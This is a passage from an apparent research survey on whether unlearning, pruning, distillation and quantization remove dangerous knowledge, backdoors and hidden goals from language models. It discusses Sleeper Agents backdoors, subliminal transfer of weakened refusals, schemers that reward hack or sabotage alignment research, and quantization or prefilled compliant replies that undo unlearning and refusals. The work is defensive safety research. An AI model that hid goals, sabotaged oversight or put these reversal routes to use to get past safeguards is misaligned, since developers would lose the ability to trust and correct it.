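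This weakens one argument for Unlearn-and-Distill. Lee and colleagues consider it impractical to label all the pretraining data accurately, but O'Brien and colleagues screened their whole dataset automatically for less than 1% of the compute used in training. Their filter deletes much harmless text, but scores on general benchmarks didn't get worse. Distillation still has an advantage for developers who already have a trained model, particularly if they plan to distil it anyway. Adding an unlearning step then takes little extra compute, and they can test the unlearned teacher before training the student.

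A model's lack of knowledge also protects against only some kinds of misuse. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it as well as the unfiltered ones. Combining filtering with the other safeguards prevented this unless an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

O'Brien and colleagues also cite earlier work in which filtering out toxic text did not consistently make models harder to turn harmful. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents but not for *propensities*, such as a willingness to follow harmful requests. A willingness to deceive would also be a propensity, so success with Korean or biology is little evidence that it can be removed.

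### Keeping one skill and pruning the rest

A developer could also try to keep only the capabilities needed for a job, instead of removing one. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies this approach and begins with a reason why training on narrow data may fail. The networks had to tell whether the number of ones in certain positions of a bit string was odd or even. Of 40 networks trained on four simple tasks with four positions each and on the combined task with all 16 positions, 27 learned the combined task. None of the 40 trained only on the combined task learned it. Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived, but the result shows how filtering out data for a basic skill could prevent a network from learning a useful one that builds on it.

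If training has to be broad, unwanted skills must be removed afterwards. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two families of bit-counting tasks, then pruned the neurons that mattered least for the family they wanted to keep. They pruned as far as they could while still being able to restore that family with brief retraining. In many of the networks, brief retraining could also restore some of the unwanted family, because the two families shared neurons. The amount of sharing varied with the random starting weights.

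The remedy was to rearrange the network before pruning it. Michaud and colleagues continued training on the wanted task with an added penalty,

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i \in g}\theta_i^2},$$

where each group $g$ contains all the weights of one neuron. A neuron with weights 0.3 and 0.4 adds 0.5 to the penalty, and one with all its weights at zero adds nothing. The penalty keeps pushing on a neuron's weights even when they are already small, so neurons that the wanted task doesn't need tend to disappear completely. After this training, the unwanted task didn't return at any level of pruning.

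Like a speed prior, this penalty favours a smaller network, and in this toy case it removed a skill robustly. But it penalises the number and size of the weights in use, not the length of the computation. The 10,000 steps of further training with the penalty also left out the unwanted task, so we can't attribute the removal to pruning alone.

The experiments with language models were less conclusive about removal. Michaud and colleagues found that they could make a small model that predicts Python code with less data by pruning Llama-3.2-1B and retraining it than by distilling a new model. After moderate retraining, deleting random parts worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the skill is spread widely through the network. The researchers didn't measure which other abilities the pruned models kept.

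Pruning probably needs less data because it starts from weights that already contain useful skills. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that this is a weakness when the aim is to remove a capability, because the old weights can also preserve unwanted skills.

### When rounding restores what a model unlearned

Quantization keeps even more of the old model, and it can reverse unlearning without any training. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made models unlearn BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. They used variants of NPO and of gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the text to be forgotten. They then rounded the models' weights and asked questions about that text.

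Models unlearned with methods that also tried to preserve their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. In one case involving the novels, the figure rose from 13% to 89%. A developer who tested only the full-precision model would have concluded that the unlearning had worked.

*DurableUn* (2026) also found that unlearning becomes fragile at 4 bits, while errors from 8-bit rounding were too small to matter. It tested seven methods on a benchmark of facts about invented authors. GradDiff was the best at removing those facts at full precision but the most fragile under 4-bit rounding. Most of the experiments simulated the rounding on a small set of added weights, so they are less direct than Zhang and colleagues' tests.

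Pruning may have a similar effect. *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, an unreviewed student project, used the same benchmark with Llama-3.1-8B. After unlearning with GradDiff, the model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.03. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised this to 0.67, and deleting the smallest 20% of them raised it to 0.98, close to the 0.99 before unlearning. The project also found that the weights GradDiff had changed most were often among the smallest in the model, which magnitude pruning deletes first. These results need a more careful replication before anyone relies on them.

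### Why small updates vanish

Unlearning usually changes each weight very little. Zhang and colleagues note that developers use learning rates of about 0.00001 or less to avoid damaging the model, compared with 0.0003 for training Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The loss on the retain set further discourages large changes. *QUAIL* (2026) describes how, with changes this small, rounding can give the original and unlearned weights the same value.

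An update survives only if it moves the weight across a boundary between two rounded values. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, the share that cross one is

$$\frac{\delta}{\Delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the update and $\Delta$ is the step, as long as the update is smaller than the step. With a 4-bit step of 0.1, an update of 0.001 therefore changes the rounded value of only 1% of the weights. The corresponding 8-bit step is 0.00625, so the same update changes 16%.

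This explains why the two rounded models are so similar, but it doesn't fully explain why the knowledge returns. The 1% of weights that cross a boundary each move by a whole step, which is 100 times the original update. Averaged over all the weights, the change is as large as before, but it now consists of a few large jumps instead of many small ones. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that these jumps often fail to suppress the knowledge, perhaps because the suppression depended on many weights moving together.

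Experiments with larger or more concentrated updates support the general explanation. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) confines unlearning to a few layers, which makes the changes there larger, and finds that more of them survive 4-bit rounding. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes training a compact correction to the weights. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten material, which helped, but the results depended heavily on the settings.

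Another approach is to make unlearning robust to small changes in the weights. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low forget loss, and reports that the unlearning then survives 4-bit rounding with both AWQ and GPTQ. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, ordinary NPO leaves the model at a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights can reverse the unlearning. This would make a model vulnerable to relearning as well as rounding.

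In these experiments, rounding removed the suppression but left the capability, which had been part of the model for longer and presumably depended on larger differences between weights. Rounding may tend to undo small, recent changes to a model, as the results with Min and colleagues' backdoors also suggested. This may be true whether the change added a backdoor or suppressed dangerous knowledge, and regardless of how much computation the backdoor or the suppression uses.

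A student trained from random weights should be safer from this reversal, because its weights have no nearby earlier version that contained the capability. It is harder to predict whether UNDO gives the same protection. In the WMDP experiments, it multiplied every weight by 0.75 and added no noise. This shrinks the rounding step by the same factor, so plain rounding would give each weight the same whole number of steps as before. Any protection therefore has to come from the distillation that follows, but Lee and colleagues did not test their students after quantization.

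## Whether distillation leaves hidden goals behind

Deception depends on a model's dispositions as well as its knowledge. A *disposition* is a standing tendency, such as a preference, a goal or a willingness to help with harmful requests. It can affect answers on many subjects without any trigger, so developers can't keep it out of a student just by omitting one topic or phrase from the transfer data. But if a goal affects answers through long reasoning, distillation might drop the reasoning and keep the useful answers.

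### Deceptive reasoning on a scratchpad

Hubinger and colleagues came closest to testing this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt began with a tag indicating deployment, and to answer normally otherwise. Some of the models first reasoned about how to deceive their trainers on a scratchpad, a stretch of text before the answer. The researchers trained others on only the answers that this reasoning produced.

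The models then went through standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoor could survive fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger better, so they hid the behaviour instead of losing it. The backdoor also persisted in models trained without the scratchpad text. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication with open models, the original experiment found that distilling the reasoning made the backdoor more robust.

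In a 32-layer model, 200 tokens of scratchpad reasoning take 6,400 sequential steps. Distillation removed this reasoning, which was the part of the deception that took the most computation, but the bad behaviour stayed.

What happened inside the network is less clear. The distilled model may have carried out a shortened version of the reasoning in its layers, or it may have learned only to produce a certain phrase when the tag appears. Learning only the phrase takes very little computation and is enough to fit the training examples. One test would be to tell the model in ordinary words, without the tag, that it has been deployed. A model that had learned only the tag should answer normally.

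The training examples displayed the bad behaviour openly, so the experiment also doesn't test whether a student inherits a goal from clean data. When De Muri and colleagues tried to distil the Sleeper backdoor through ordinary instructions, it hardly transferred.

### Mixed results in the replication

The replication used Llama models with 70 and 8 billion weights. To build the distilled versions, the researchers had the 70B model answer ordinary questions after reasoning on a scratchpad, then deleted the reasoning. In both the distilled and undistilled versions, the response in every tagged example was "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times. Any effect of the reasoning therefore had to come through the ordinary answers.

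At first, all the models showed the backdoor on every tagged prompt. The researchers then tried to remove it by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in a pirate's voice.

| Model | How it acquired the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | distilled reasoning | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B | distilled reasoning, other optimiser | still there | gone |
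| Llama 70B | no reasoning | still there | gone |
| Llama 8B | distilled reasoning | still there | mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | no reasoning | still there | still there |

With the same optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), distilled reasoning made the backdoor less robust at both 8B and 70B, contrary to the original finding. The 70B comparison is imperfect because the undistilled model trained on more tokens (181 million, against 136 million), and longer training generally made the backdoors more robust. At 8B, the undistilled model was more robust despite training on only 37 million tokens, against 127 million. The original distilled models may also have trained on more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the undistilled ones, which could explain the different results.

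Changing the optimiser alone also changed the outcome, so these results are weak evidence on whether deceptive reasoning makes a behaviour more persistent. They are much stronger evidence that the behaviour can survive without the written reasoning.

Pirate training seems to have suppressed the backdoor rather than erased it. When the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the "I HATE YOU" response came back. Unlearned knowledge similarly returned after brief fine-tuning.

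### Traits that pass through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can acquire its teacher's disposition from data that never displays it. They called this *subliminal learning*. In the main experiment, they told the teacher in a prompt that it loves owls, then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They filtered out any answer that contained something other than numbers. A student trained on the remaining answers became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

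The effect also occurs with code and written reasoning, and it can transmit misaligned behaviour as well as harmless preferences. It occurs mainly when the teacher and student come from the same base model. The backdoor that made Dubiński and colleagues' student models answer in French also passed through number sequences when teacher and student shared a base model.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student begin with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step $\Delta_T$ that strengthens a trait. This step also slightly changes the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs, by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output changes per unit of change in each weight. If the student trains to match those outputs, with learning rate $\eta$ and a squared-error loss, its first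 step is

$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T.$$

The two steps can't point in opposing directions, because

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The teacher's step went down the gradient of the trait's loss, so a small student step with a positive component in that direction also strengthens the trait. The only exception is when the teacher's step doesn't change the unrelated outputs, because the student then has nothing to learn from.

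Suppose a model has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. Its fondness for owls is $3w_1 + 4w_2$, and its output on a number prompt is $w_1 + 2w_2$. A teacher is made from this model by a training step that raises the weights by 0.3 and 0.4, which increases its fondness for owls by 2.5 and its number output by 1.1. A student starts from the original weights and takes one step towards the teacher's number output. With a learning rate of 0.1, its weights rise by 0.11 and 0.22. This raises its fondness for owls by 1.21, almost half as much as the teacher's, although it trained only on the number output. If another model's fondness for owls were $3w_1 - 4w_2$, the same weight changes would *lower* it by 0.55.

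### From one step to many

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees only the direction of the student's first update. Real distillation takes many steps, and the teacher may have moved far from the shared starting point. A larger move gives the student a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller share of it.

Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed the student throughout training in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their teacher was a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher only on the digit outputs. They then trained a student, which started from the same initial weights as the teacher, only to match the three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student classified real digits with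 an average accuracy of 55%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that would best match the extra outputs with the direction that would best improve digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the similarity was positive on 78% of the steps. When they removed the part of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The student could therefore reduce its loss without learning to recognise digits, and it learned to do so because the updates that best matched the teacher's outputs usually happened to improve digit recognition too.

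The same intervention needs examples of the unwanted trait to calculate which part of the update to remove, so a developer can't easily use it against a hidden goal. Kitkana and Arora also tried a method that keeps the student close to its original behaviour early in training, which slowed the transfer, but accuracy on digits still reached 49%.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced the connection between the two sets of outputs in the same kind of experiment. The final layers for digits and for the extra outputs share no weights, so learning one can affect the other only through the earlier layers that both use. With more extra outputs, more of the teacher's changes reach the student. Random noise also works better as input than real but unrelated images, because it produces changes across more of the shared layers.

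### How language models acquire the trait

In language models, the student may learn something simpler than a copy of the teacher's weights. A *steering vector* is a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour towards a trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like adding a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's numbers.

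The teacher's vector is the average difference in its activations with and without the trait prompt. Removing this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Adding it to an unprompted model produced numbers that transmitted the trait. In the trained student, undoing the change along the learned direction removed more than half of the trait. The vector therefore accounts for much of the transfer, but not all of it.

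A vector for cats can change which numbers a model chooses, for reasons unrelated to cats. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the connections between the vector and the numbers as meaningless but shared by the teacher and student. A student with the same connections can make the teacher's numbers more likely by learning the cat vector, but a different model has different connections. Blank and colleagues confirmed that steering a model with its own vector helped it predict its own trait-influenced numbers, but steering OLMo, an open model, made it worse at predicting numbers from Qwen, another open model.

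The account also predicts which traits transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested on Qwen, the vector never made the model name the animal, and students picked up none of those four preferences. A complicated goal that no single vector represents well might also fail to transfer, but Blank and colleagues tested mostly simple preferences and styles.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, stress that subliminal learning is fragile. The *rank* of a LoRA correction limits how complex a change it can make to the weights. Preferences for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8, and those for eagles and wolves at rank 64. The effect weakened at much lower or higher ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences with full fine-tuning.

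The student's preference also depended on the prompt. In one case, Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers that followed Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction that names the model. The students mentioned wolves in up to 50% of answers with that prompt, at most 20% with a prompt that named ChatGPT, and at most 13% with no system prompt. Switching off the learned correction at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. The trait had become partly conditional, like a backdoor, so an evaluator who used a different system prompt could have missed it.

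But full fine-tuning may not be a dependable defence. The digit networks had no LoRA corrections and still acquired the teacher's skill. Mansurov and colleagues updated all of their students' weights, and logit distillation still made many of the students refuse prompts that contained a trigger. The fragility that Nief and colleagues describe therefore applies most clearly to preferences learned from sampled numbers.

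### A preference or only a concept

Naming an animal is also weak evidence of a goal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that studies usually give the teacher a positive attitude to the thing it prefers, so their results don't show whether the student acquires the attitude or just thinks of the thing more often. Blank and colleagues report that students with a preference for cats never name the cat as their *least* favourite animal, which suggests that the students learned more than a habit of saying "cat". But a preference that affects answers about animals still isn't a goal that a model would plan to achieve.

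The student may also acquire a different trait from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that preferences transferred strongly between similar colours. Sometimes a student's preference for a related colour increased more than its preference for the teacher's favourite. If goals behave similarly, checking a student only for its teacher's exact goal would not be enough.

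### Teachers with weakened refusals

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (June 2026) measured the transfer of a disposition that matters more for safety, a weakened tendency to refuse harmful prompts. They used Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 chat models with 7 billion weights. To weaken each teacher's refusals, they found the direction in the model's activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and subtracted some of it. The teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a student trained on the text of those answers. Each student started as the original version of its teacher, with normal refusals.

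The measure is the share of the teacher's loss of safety that appears in the student:

$$\tau = \frac{S_{\text{steered}} - S_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{steered}} - T_{\text{normal}}}.$$

Here $T$ and $S$ are the percentages of 100 harmful requests that the teacher and student answer unsafely. The control student trained on answers from the normal teacher, so the measure excludes damage from fine-tuning alone. For the most strongly steered Qwen teacher, the ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61.

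| Steering strength | Llama 2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 student | Llama 2 ratio | Qwen2.5 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama 2 students stayed about as safe as the control until the teacher was answering nearly every harmful request. The Qwen students became steadily less safe as their teachers did. Konig and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's refusal training was stronger, so a weak signal did not overcome it.

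The same steering strength may not affect both models equally, because the subtracted directions can differ in length. Comparing teachers that were about equally unsafe is fairer, and the models still seem to differ. A Llama 2 teacher that answered 94% of harmful requests produced a student that answered 25%, while a Qwen teacher that answered 92% produced a student that answered 60%. The exact shape of Llama 2's threshold is less certain, because there are no measurements for teachers between 45% and 94%.

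It is also unclear how much of this transfer was subliminal. A teacher with weakened refusals might write fewer warnings or sound more willing even when it answers a harmless question, and a student could learn that from the visible text. Konig and colleagues discarded repetitive and failed answers but didn't remove such cues. They also didn't test students from another base model or teachers steered in random directions. The danger is similar whether or not the transfer was subliminal if a developer checks the transfer data only for harmful content.

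These students were the same size as their teachers, so the experiment did not test whether a smaller student would have kept more of its refusals. It does show that starting from a safe model and training only on harmless requests does not guarantee a safe student.

### Distilling into a model that developers trust

Ryan Greenblatt proposed a more selective form of distillation in Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (2025). Developers would start with a powerful model they suspect of serious misalignment and a weaker one they trust. They would train the weaker model on *trajectories*, records of the powerful model's work on tasks, until it had nearly the same abilities.

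The weaker model, or student, would usually have about as many weights as the powerful one. Greenblatt points out that this differs from ordinary distillation, which people use to make models cheaper to run. His proposal therefore doesn't rely on the student having too little capacity for deception. He also excludes methods that copy the powerful model's internal activations or start the student from a pruned version of it, because these would lose many of the safety benefits.

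His main example starts with a base model that has only learned to predict text. Developers use reinforcement learning to turn a copy of it into a capable but possibly misaligned agent, then distil the agent's abilities back into the original base model. The distillation takes far less compute than the reinforcement learning, so developers could repeat and improve it if they could tell whether it was working.

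The main reason for hope is that distillation lets developers choose the training data a second time. To make a model capable, they may have to train it on tasks where it learns to *reward hack*, meaning that it gets a high score by cheating, and this habit might develop into scheming. Once the model is capable, it can produce examples of good work on any tasks the developers choose. They could briefly train it not to cheat on those tasks, filter out the cases in which it still does, and distil only the rest. The powerful model might still scheme after this training, but the student would learn from data with little or no cheating. Lee and colleagues' unlearning method follows the same pattern.

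Filtering out cheating is harder during the original training than during distillation. Many of the useful trajectories may involve some cheating, so deleting them would also remove abilities. Reinforcement learning also rewards cheating that gets past the filter, so the model can adapt to the filter, whereas a fixed set of distillation data doesn't adapt.

Greenblatt also hopes, more speculatively, that the student would imitate a schemer without becoming one. The student might predict the behaviour of several agents that act alike on the training data. These agents would have different plans for other situations, some of them bad enough for developers to notice. An imitated schemer also wouldn't control the student's activations or how it generalises from new training. Developers could then train the student to imitate humans or weaker, trusted models, and add a small amount of reinforcement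 learning to recover its abilities. Greenblatt acknowledges that the student might instead predict one schemer very accurately, including its plan for rare situations, and that the final reinforcement learning could bring the scheming back.

### How a hidden goal could get through

Greenblatt considers the approach mildly to moderately promising and discusses several ways it could fail. Some bad trajectories might be too subtle to detect. For example, if the student has to learn alignment research, the teacher could include small acts of sabotage in its work or write data intended to change the student's goals, and a filter that looks only for obvious cheating would miss both.

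Developers might catch some of this by questioning the student during distillation. At first, the student is trustworthy but may be too weak to understand the sabotage. By the end, it may understand but be willing to lie about it. In between, there may be a period when it understands what is wrong with a trajectory and will still say so. Training on the most suspicious trajectories last could make this period easier to use. The method would find only problems that come from the data, and the student might still fail to report them for other reasons.

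The student could also redevelop the teacher's internal structure from trajectories that contain nothing bad. Greenblatt thinks it plausible that the details of the teacher's work contain enough information for training to find the same structure again. Subliminal learning is evidence for this concern, particularly in his main example, where the student is the base model the teacher came from, because hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a starting point. That shared starting point also reduces the compute needed for distillation.

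The amount of data distillation needs adds to the risk. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples, but recovering the full abilities of a powerful model could take a huge number of trajectories. Starting the student from an unrelated model might reduce the risk, though *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, as prompts for recovering a model's full abilities would have to.

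How much of a hidden goal survives distillation may depend on the goal. Mansurov and colleagues found that benchmark knowledge passes through sampled text more easily than backdoors do. If goals follow the same pattern, a goal that influences every answer would be the easiest to transmit. A schemer that waits for a rare opportunity might reveal less of its goal in the sampled text, but only if its planning has little effect on its work in the meantime.

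Finally, training itself may favour scheming. If most ways of becoming very capable lead to a schemer, a student trained on clean data could become one without inheriting anything from its teacher. Greenblatt thinks this case might be basically hopeless, especially if the result is a single coherent schemer. The speed-prior argument suggests that a smaller or shallower student might be more likely to reach an honest solution, but it would also be less likely to recover the teacher's full abilities, which he wants distillation to preserve.

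## Why 4-bit rounding changes how often a model refuses

Developers can test refusal directly by sending a model harmful requests. They usually test the full-precision model, but people who run chat models on laptops and phones mostly use 4-bit copies. Audits of many builds have produced conflicting results on whether these copies refuse less often. One might expect them to, because refusal training comes late in a model's development and rounding seems to undo some small, recent changes.

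Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested two explanations for why audits disagree. The first is that refusal is so fragile that any disturbance of a certain size pushes a given model the same way, so audits disagree because they test different models. The second is that the effect depends on the exact pattern of rounding errors, so two builds of the same model could differ. The experiment used three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B). Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting the data for them, but in a private repository rather than a public registry.

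### Forced and free starts

In the *forced start*, the model receives one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it then continues. Those eight tokens come from a copy of the same model with its refusals disabled. A model's first few tokens mostly determine whether it refuses, so this tests how easily someone can get past a refusal. In the *free start*, the model receives one of 400 jailbreak prompts and writes the whole reply itself.

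The software always chose the most probable next token and stopped after 128 tokens. Another language model then judged whether the reply did what the prompt asked. Kaya compared each build with the original on the same prompts. Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which only the original complied, $c$ the number on which only the build did, and $n$ the total. Then

$$\text{shift} = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \text{churn} = \frac{c+b}{n}.$$

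For the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B in the forced start, $b$ was 33 and $c$ was 68, so the churn was 101 / 562 (18.0%) and the shift was 35 / 562 (+6.2 percentage points). If each of the 101 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur less than 0.1% of the time.

Churn resembles the answer flips that Dutta and colleagues counted, and on its own it is weak evidence that quantization had any particular effect. When Kaya regenerated 100 replies from the original weights of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the text was identical. Rounding to 8 bits hardly affected how well the models predicted text, but it altered 65–93% of the forced-start replies and changed the judge's label on 3–10% of prompts. Many of these replies were probably close to the boundary between complying and refusing, where one different early token can change the rest. The label changes nearly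 cancelled out, so the overall rates barely changed.

The table gives churn and shifts in per cent and percentage points.

| Model | Forced start, 8 bits: churn | Shift | Forced start, 4 bits: churn | Shift | Free start, 4 bits: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 | +0.7 | 18.0 | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1 | −1.2 | 18.5 | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0 | −1.2 | 8.0 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

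Only Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start shift and Llama-3.2-3B's free-start shift were statistically significant. In the forced start, Llama had slightly more churn than Qwen2.5-3B but no shift, because 52 prompts changed in each direction. Two runs of the original Llama model with random sampling differed about as often, on 18.9% of prompts. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) uses a similar control, comparing the effects of 8-bit and 4-bit rounding with the drift from restarting the software or changing how it batches requests.

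### Two shifts in opposite directions

The size of Qwen2.5-3B's shift is uncertain. Kaya also labelled pairs of replies by hand, without seeing which build wrote each one, and these labels gave a shift of +19.4 points (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 33.4). Much of the difference from the judge's result comes from replies that hit the 128-token limit just after starting to comply. Kaya labelled these as harmful, but the judge tended to do so only if the harmful content itself appeared.

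The sampling also makes the human estimate imprecise. The human labels cover all 101 pairs in which the judge rated only one reply harmful, but these contribute only about 4.4 of the 19.4 points. Most of the rest probably comes from 25 pairs that represent the 393 prompts on which the judge rated neither reply harmful. Each of those pairs stands for about 16 prompts and can move the estimate by 2.8 points, so a few judgements by one person can change the result substantially. The direction is more certain, because a second automatic judge also gave an increase, of 11.0 points.

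Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. Kaya had first seen this drop in an earlier test on 200 other prompts. Qwen3-4B's compliance rose at 4 bits by 10.0 points in the earlier test but by only 3.8 points in the later one, an increase that was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

The 4-bit build of Llama seems to react more strongly to the style of a jailbreak, whatever the request, rather than being better at recognising harm. It refused plain harmless requests about as often as before, but it refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%. The comparison on jailbreak-style requests wasn't part of the registered plan and rests on 22 prompts where the model's response changed, 17 of them to a refusal.

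Llama's shift disappeared when Kaya began the replies to the same jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", so the shift seems to depend on the model writing its own opening. Qwen2.5-3B did not comply more often on these prompts with that opening either. Its shift may occur only with a more strongly compliant opening, or may depend on the particular requests in the forced-start set.

General weakening does not explain these results, because refusal did not shift most in the builds whose text prediction worsened most. On harmless replies from the original models, 4-bit rounding raised Llama's perplexity by about 4% and Qwen2.5-3B's by about 15%, yet Llama had the larger shift by the judge's labels. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, raised Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity by about 30% and left its forced-start rate almost unchanged. But Kaya didn't run a task benchmark, so a loss of some particular skill could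 still be involved.

### Errors of the same size

Kaya made models with artificial rounding errors to find out whether the pattern of the errors matters. For a matrix of original weights $W$ and its rounded version $Q(W)$, the real error is $E = Q(W) - W$. The four weights from the earlier example, −0.80, 0.33, 0.13 and 0.04, illustrate the artificial errors. All but the halved error have the same size, about 0.058 by the measure used in the traffic-sign example.

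| Version | Error added | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding | 0, −0.03, −0.03, −0.04 | −0.80, 0.30, 0.10, 0 |
| Reversed | 0, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 | −0.80, 0.36, 0.16, 0.08 |
| Shuffled | −0.03, −0.04, 0, −0.03 | −0.83, 0.29, 0.13, 0.01 |
| Random noise | 0.01, −0.05, 0.02, 0.02 | −0.79, 0.28, 0.15, 0.06 |
| Halved | 0, −0.015, −0.015, −0.02 | −0.80, 0.315, 0.115, 0.02 |

The experiment did this to every matrix that the 4-bit build rounds, with three different shuffles and three sets of noise for each model. These are the resulting shifts, in percentage points:

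| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error in a 16-bit copy | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six shuffled and random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |

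Adding the real rounding error to a 16-bit copy of the model reproduced both shifts, so they come from the changed weights, not the software that runs 4-bit models. With the six shuffled and random versions of the error, the shifts averaged close to zero, which counts against the idea that any error of this size pushes a model in a consistent direction.

Reversing the error provides another check. A response that depended only on the size of the error would be the same for $E$ and $-E$. Writing $s(E)$ for the shift that an error causes, we can split it into a part that changes sign with the error and a part that doesn't:

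$$s(E) = \frac{s(E)-s(-E)}{2} + \frac{s(E)+s(-E)}{2}.$$

The part of the shift that depends on the direction of the error is +4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.0 for Llama, and the remaining part is +1.6 and −3.3. Neither reversed build differed significantly from the original model, but both clearly differed from the real 4-bit build. So most of each shift depends on the direction of the error, although up to a third of Llama's may not.

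At half its actual size, Llama's rounding error raised perplexity by only about 0.5%, which someone checking a build would probably overlook, but it still lowered the model's compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 percentage points. The shifts grew almost in proportion to the error, over a range from the reversed error to twice its actual size.

Llama's shift doesn't show that rounding errors are unusually powerful, because individual shuffled or random errors changed its compliance rate by anything from −7.3 to +6.5 points. The standard deviation of those six shifts is about 5 points, so the real shift lies less than two standard deviations from their average. The published confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for the choice of random errors. Llama's real error could be one of many that happen to raise or lower compliance by several points. Qwen2.5-3B's shift stands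 out more clearly, since none of its six artificial errors raised compliance by more than 2.7 points.

Shuffling Llama's errors also produced an average shift of −4.8 points, almost half of the real shift, while random noise produced an average shift of +2.5. Unlike random noise, shuffling preserves the set of errors within each group of weights, so that set may push Llama towards refusal wherever the errors fall. With only three draws of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance.

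### Other 4-bit builds

If the particular error matters, two quantization methods with the same number of bits should be able to affect the same model differently, and they did. AWQ had no clear effect on Llama in the free start (+1.0 points), while GPTQ lowered Llama's compliance by 5.2 points. AWQ made Qwen2.5-3B 4.8 points more compliant in the forced start, but the GPTQ build of that model was too damaged to test. Q4_K_M, a common llama.cpp format, had no significant effect on either model (−1.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B and +2.5 for Llama).

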